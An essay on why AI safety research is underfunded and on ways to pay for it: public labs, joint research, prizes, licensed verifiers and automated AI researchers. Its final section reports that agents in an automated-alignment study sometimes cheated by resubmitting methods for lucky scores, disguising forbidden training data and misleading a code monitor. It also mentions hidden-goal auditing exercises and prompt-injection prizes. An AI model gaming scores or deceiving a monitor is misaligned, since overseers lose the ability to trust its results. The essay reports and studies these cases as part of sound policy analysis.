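### Why rivals pay for too little basic research

Suppose five labs would each save $100 million if somebody found a reliable way to inspect a model's goals. The research costs $50 million and has a one-in-five chance of success. Together, the labs would expect to save $100 million, twice the cost. But a lab that funded the research alone would expect to save only $20 million, and its rivals would copy the method for free, so no lab pays. If the five split the bill, each would pay $10 million and expect to save $20 million. The example leaves out the benefit to people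 outside the industry, which may be the largest part of the benefit from safety research.

The discovery is also hard to sell. As the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962, a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Patents protect a catalytic converter fairly well, but they give little protection to a finding such as "this kind of training teaches models to hide their reasoning". The problem is worse because a lab may not know whether its chance of success is one in five or one in 500.

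Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by American companies earned society a return of about 55 per cent, while the companies themselves earned about 21 per cent. Their figures cover research of every kind, and the gap is probably wider for safety research that mainly protects people outside the company.

Labs do safety research and publish much of it, partly because some of it is profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew largely out of alignment research and made chatbots much easier to sell. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell the two apart. Rivals have the least reason to fund safety work that doesn't also make their models more capable or easier to sell. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per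 cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. The team responsible broke up within a year, and Jan Leike, one of its leaders, said it had struggled to get enough computing power.

### Public research

A government can pay for research whose benefits no firm could keep to itself. It can also build a working example when an industry insists that something is impractical, as the FAA, the American aviation regulator, did with fuel tanks.

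On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island and killed all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in the centre wing tank had ignited, most likely because of a short circuit. One remedy is inerting, which replaces much of the air above the fuel with nitrogen so that the vapour can't burn. Some military aircraft already had inerting systems. But advisory groups in which airlines and manufacturers took a large part told the FAA in 1998 and again in 2001 that inerting airliners would cost far more than it was worth.

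The FAA's own engineers then built a simpler system. Their tests indicated that cutting oxygen in the tank from the normal 21 per cent to about 12 was enough at low altitude, while military designs had aimed for about 9. The easier target allowed lighter equipment. In the FAA's system, compressed air from the engines flows through bundles of hollow fibres, oxygen escapes through the fibre walls faster than nitrogen, and the remaining nitrogen-rich air goes into the tank. The FAA showed the prototype in 2002 and flew it on Airbus and Boeing aircraft in 2003. It proposed a rule in 2005 and issued it in July 2008. The rule required airlines to modify roughly 2,700 existing aircraft over about nine years.

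The industry therefore raised its strongest objections before the prototype existed, and the rule came afterward. The prototype made it very hard to argue that no practical system existed, though airlines still objected to the cost of modifying old aircraft.

The FAA used its own engineers, laboratories and test aircraft to produce a demonstration that any manufacturer could build on. A public laboratory could do something similar for AI by building a monitoring system that labs had called too slow or too expensive. Testing whether an AI is trustworthy would be harder, because the FAA started from a known principle, could measure the oxygen in a fuel tank, and had a military system to simplify. No comparable test of trustworthiness exists for a public laboratory to start from.

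A government that wants safety methods that don't exist yet has to fund speculative research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries. Britain's research agency ARIA has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and private donors announced a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023.

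These sums are small for the size of the problem. In the early 1970s, General Motors alone spent about six times as much on catalytic converters as the Alignment Project has raised, even before adjusting for inflation. Public researchers also need access to the strongest models, which the labs control.

One large advantage of grants over other ways of paying for research is that the funder doesn't have to define success in advance. It can back several unrelated ideas and drop those that make no progress. But without a definition of success, nobody has to deliver anything, and a programme can produce many respectable papers without producing a safety method.

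### Joint research among labs

Labs could also share the cost, as in the five-lab example. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which supports outside safety research and runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models.

Closer cooperation raises questions under antitrust law. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

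The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research under a contract. Partners who notify the government can also limit their liability in a lawsuit to actual damages, instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover labs that designed attack tests together or exchanged technical benchmarks. It doesn't cover agreements that restrict the sale of a product, or exchanges of price information that the research doesn't require.

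A joint pause carries more antitrust risk. If labs contract with each other to stop whenever one of their models fails a danger test, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restriction of output. Having an independent auditor trigger the pause would help the labs' defence but would not remove the risk. A lab that stops on its own has made no agreement to challenge, and labs break no antitrust rule by obeying a law that orders them all to stop.

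Felstead discusses several ways to make the law clearer:

- Congress could amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific safety risk.
- A draft bill by the Law Reform Institute, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, would exempt the exchange of information or help to prevent, investigate or reduce such risks. It follows a 2015 law that did the same for cybersecurity threats.
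- The antitrust agencies could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. The old ones offered protection if the partners held no more than 20 per cent of a market, or if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside, which would rarely help the leading labs.
- Labs could ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan in advance.

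Official guidance wouldn't stop private companies from suing. Felstead also doubts that ordinary safety cooperation is illegal now, but argues that legal uncertainty alone may deter it. That seems plausible, though the uncertainty is also a convenient excuse for a lab that would rather not share.

The American car makers had a joint research programme too, and used it to agree that none of them would adopt a precaution before the others. An antitrust exemption for AI labs should therefore cover sharing results but leave each lab free to adopt precautions before the others do. Even a well-designed joint project, unlike separate ones, can leave the labs with no tested alternative if the idea they all backed fails.

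### Prizes and advance market commitments

A funder that doesn't know who is most likely to find a method can offer a prize to anyone who finds one, instead of paying for effort through grants or joint projects. In an advance market commitment, the funder promises to buy a future product on stated terms, so the developer also has to produce it in quantity.

The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise vaccines for poor countries. A manufacturer had to promise a number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it received this share of the money:

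subsidy = (doses promised per year / 200 million) × $1.5 billion

The fund paid the subsidy as an extra $3.50 a dose until the manufacturer's share ran out. A company that promised 30 million doses a year was entitled to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. It therefore earned $7 a dose on roughly its first 64 million doses and at most $3.50 on the remaining 236 million. The high early price helped pay for factories, and the $3.50 cap kept the vaccine affordable afterwards. The fund paid nothing to a company that produced no acceptable vaccine.

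GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010, and an Indian manufacturer later qualified with a cheaper vaccine. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme's vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the countries concerned caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in other ways. More important for AI safety, GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already at a late stage of development. So although the commitment is good evidence that guaranteed payment can expand production, it is weak evidence that such payment can bring about a discovery.

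It also depended on defining success precisely. A vaccine had to protect against specified strains, suit the health systems of poor countries and pass review by the World Health Organization. Without such terms, the donors might have paid for a useless vaccine, or manufacturers might have feared that the donors would find an excuse not to pay.

Britain's longitude prize shows how hard this can be even with a numerical target. An Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. John Harrison's watch did better than that on its voyages to the West Indies in the 1760s, but the judges wondered whether one good watch was a fluke. They gave him half the money only after he had explained how it worked, and wanted to see copies before paying the rest. Harrison thought this deeply unfair, but the judges' concern was reasonable because the navy needed a method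 that other watchmakers could repeat.

Some alignment targets could meet the condition. A funder could pay for a defence against prompt injection that withstood several thousand new attacks while the agent still did its job. The attacks would have to stay secret until the entrant had submitted the final version, or entrants would train on them. This approach also suits preventing misuse and false claims about a supplied document, at least in the forms that testers can score.

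In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to get a model to reveal what it knows even when a false answer would look better to the people training it. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. It had no test to show that a method worked, so its researchers judged each proposal by trying to think of a case in which it would fail. This was a sensible and inexpensive way to fund promising ideas, but it would be a poor basis for a billion-dollar commitment.

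Funders could have one team train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then offer a prize for discovering it. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, and three of the four teams found the goal. Judges could easily tell who had won because they would already know the goal. But the winning technique might not find a goal that had developed by accident, which might look quite different inside the model.

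### Competing private verifiers

A company that sells safety tests to every lab can profit from an invention that a single lab would have to share with its rivals. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to create an industry of such companies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that existing rules and standards require companies to manage risks but don't specify what an AI system must achieve or how to measure it. They also don't trust standards bodies to fill this gap, because that would leave political choices to private experts who don't answer to the public.

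Under one proposal, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI developers must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to develop better and cheaper techniques, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcomes. The fees developers pay should therefore fund new ways of testing and controlling models.

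California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, adopts only part of this idea. The law requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

| | Regulatory market | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines success | The government sets outcomes | The state reviews existing standards; applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods |
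| What a verifier must show | That its approach achieves the outcomes | Expertise, independence and the ability to manage conflicts of interest |
| Whether developers must use one | Yes | No |
| What a developer gains | Permission to operate | An audit that a court may consider but that doesn't decide a lawsuit |

From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register before selling audits of compliance with state AI law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the law also bars them from evaluating their own earlier work. An executive order of 18 September moved the deadline for publishing the criteria for verifiers from January 2028 to May 2027.

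Without an obligation to buy, demand may be too weak to fund much research. The recommendations of 18 November, which are not yet law, would change that. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, which are closer to her original proposal than SB 813 is.

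Developers might choose the most lenient verifier. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) answers that verifiers would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because to keep its licence each would have to prove that it achieved the outcomes the government set. This works only if the government can tell whether a verifier has achieved them. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay verifiers. Rewarding them only for catching unsafe behaviour can fail, because developers learn how hard the verifiers are looking and adjust, which leaves less to catch. The paper recommends paying verifiers unless they miss something they should have found, but that also requires somebody to discover what they missed.

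An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan persuaded the regulator to assign auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and have some of their readings checked. Auditors in this group became 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

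SB 813 lets developers pay their verifier at market rates but bans fees that depend on the result. Developers can still choose the verifier, and a strict one may lose next year's contract. California could remove this pressure by assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund. Having a second inspector check their work, as in Gujarat, would be feasible for prompt injection but not for a verdict that a model is trustworthy, because the second inspector would have no better test than the first.

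Independence has other drawbacks. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family as those in the attack. Verifiers also need experts, many of whom have worked for the labs or own shares in them. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent lab employees off verifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. Each of these rules would make it harder to hire the people most likely to invent a better test.

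### AI systems as researchers

AI systems might make the search itself much cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models. The problems were:

- sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection
- power seeking
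- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the existing research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see it before trying again.

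The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 therefore earned 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark while neglecting another. With three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product, so a method that earned 0.6, 0.6 and 0 would score 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 0.4. The study also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

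For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the treated models did better than untreated ones in nearly all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But in two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

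For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the problems, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's other abilities. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't help.

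Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from their failures, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a result. The agents' figure also came from the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. A fairer reading is that a team of agents that can try 150 methods in two days has an advantage over a person who can try one. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training hardware, while the researchers earned $150.

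In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Two of the study's three authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

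The study found 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents disguised forbidden training data or misled the monitor. None of the reported methods came from a detected cheat, but agents that tried harder to hide their cheating might have escaped detection.

Most of the agents' methods adapted published techniques. On sycophancy, 98 per cent used a version of the same approach. An adaptation that reliably fixes a problem nobody could fix before is still a new method. Lower research costs also make it worth trying ideas that are less likely to succeed. In the two-firm game with a waiver, research costs 10, so a firm whose rival isn't investing gains from trying only if its chance of success is above one in three. If research cost 1, the chance would only need to be above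 one in 30.

For failures that researchers can already measure, automated research may therefore find some unknown methods as well as speed up the work. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. For this reason, Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a limit. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, since each attempt would take so long. They propose having AI turn a few examples of a new failure into a test. This could be very useful once someone has noticed a model misbehaving, but a successfully hidden goal leaves no examples to start from.

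Asking AI systems to solve the problem without a test carries a different risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AI systems that do research honestly could produce a convincing body of work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect. Suppose hundreds of automated studies find a model trustworthy, but all assume that its written reasoning reflects its real reasons. So many studies would make a lab more confident, but they wouldn't make the assumption any more likely to be true.

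Good tests become more valuable as it gets easier to search for safety methods, because one test can then guide thousands of attempts. But a lab that invents a test and publishes it helps its rivals as much as itself, so the economic case for public or joint funding is at least as strong for tests as for the methods they measure.
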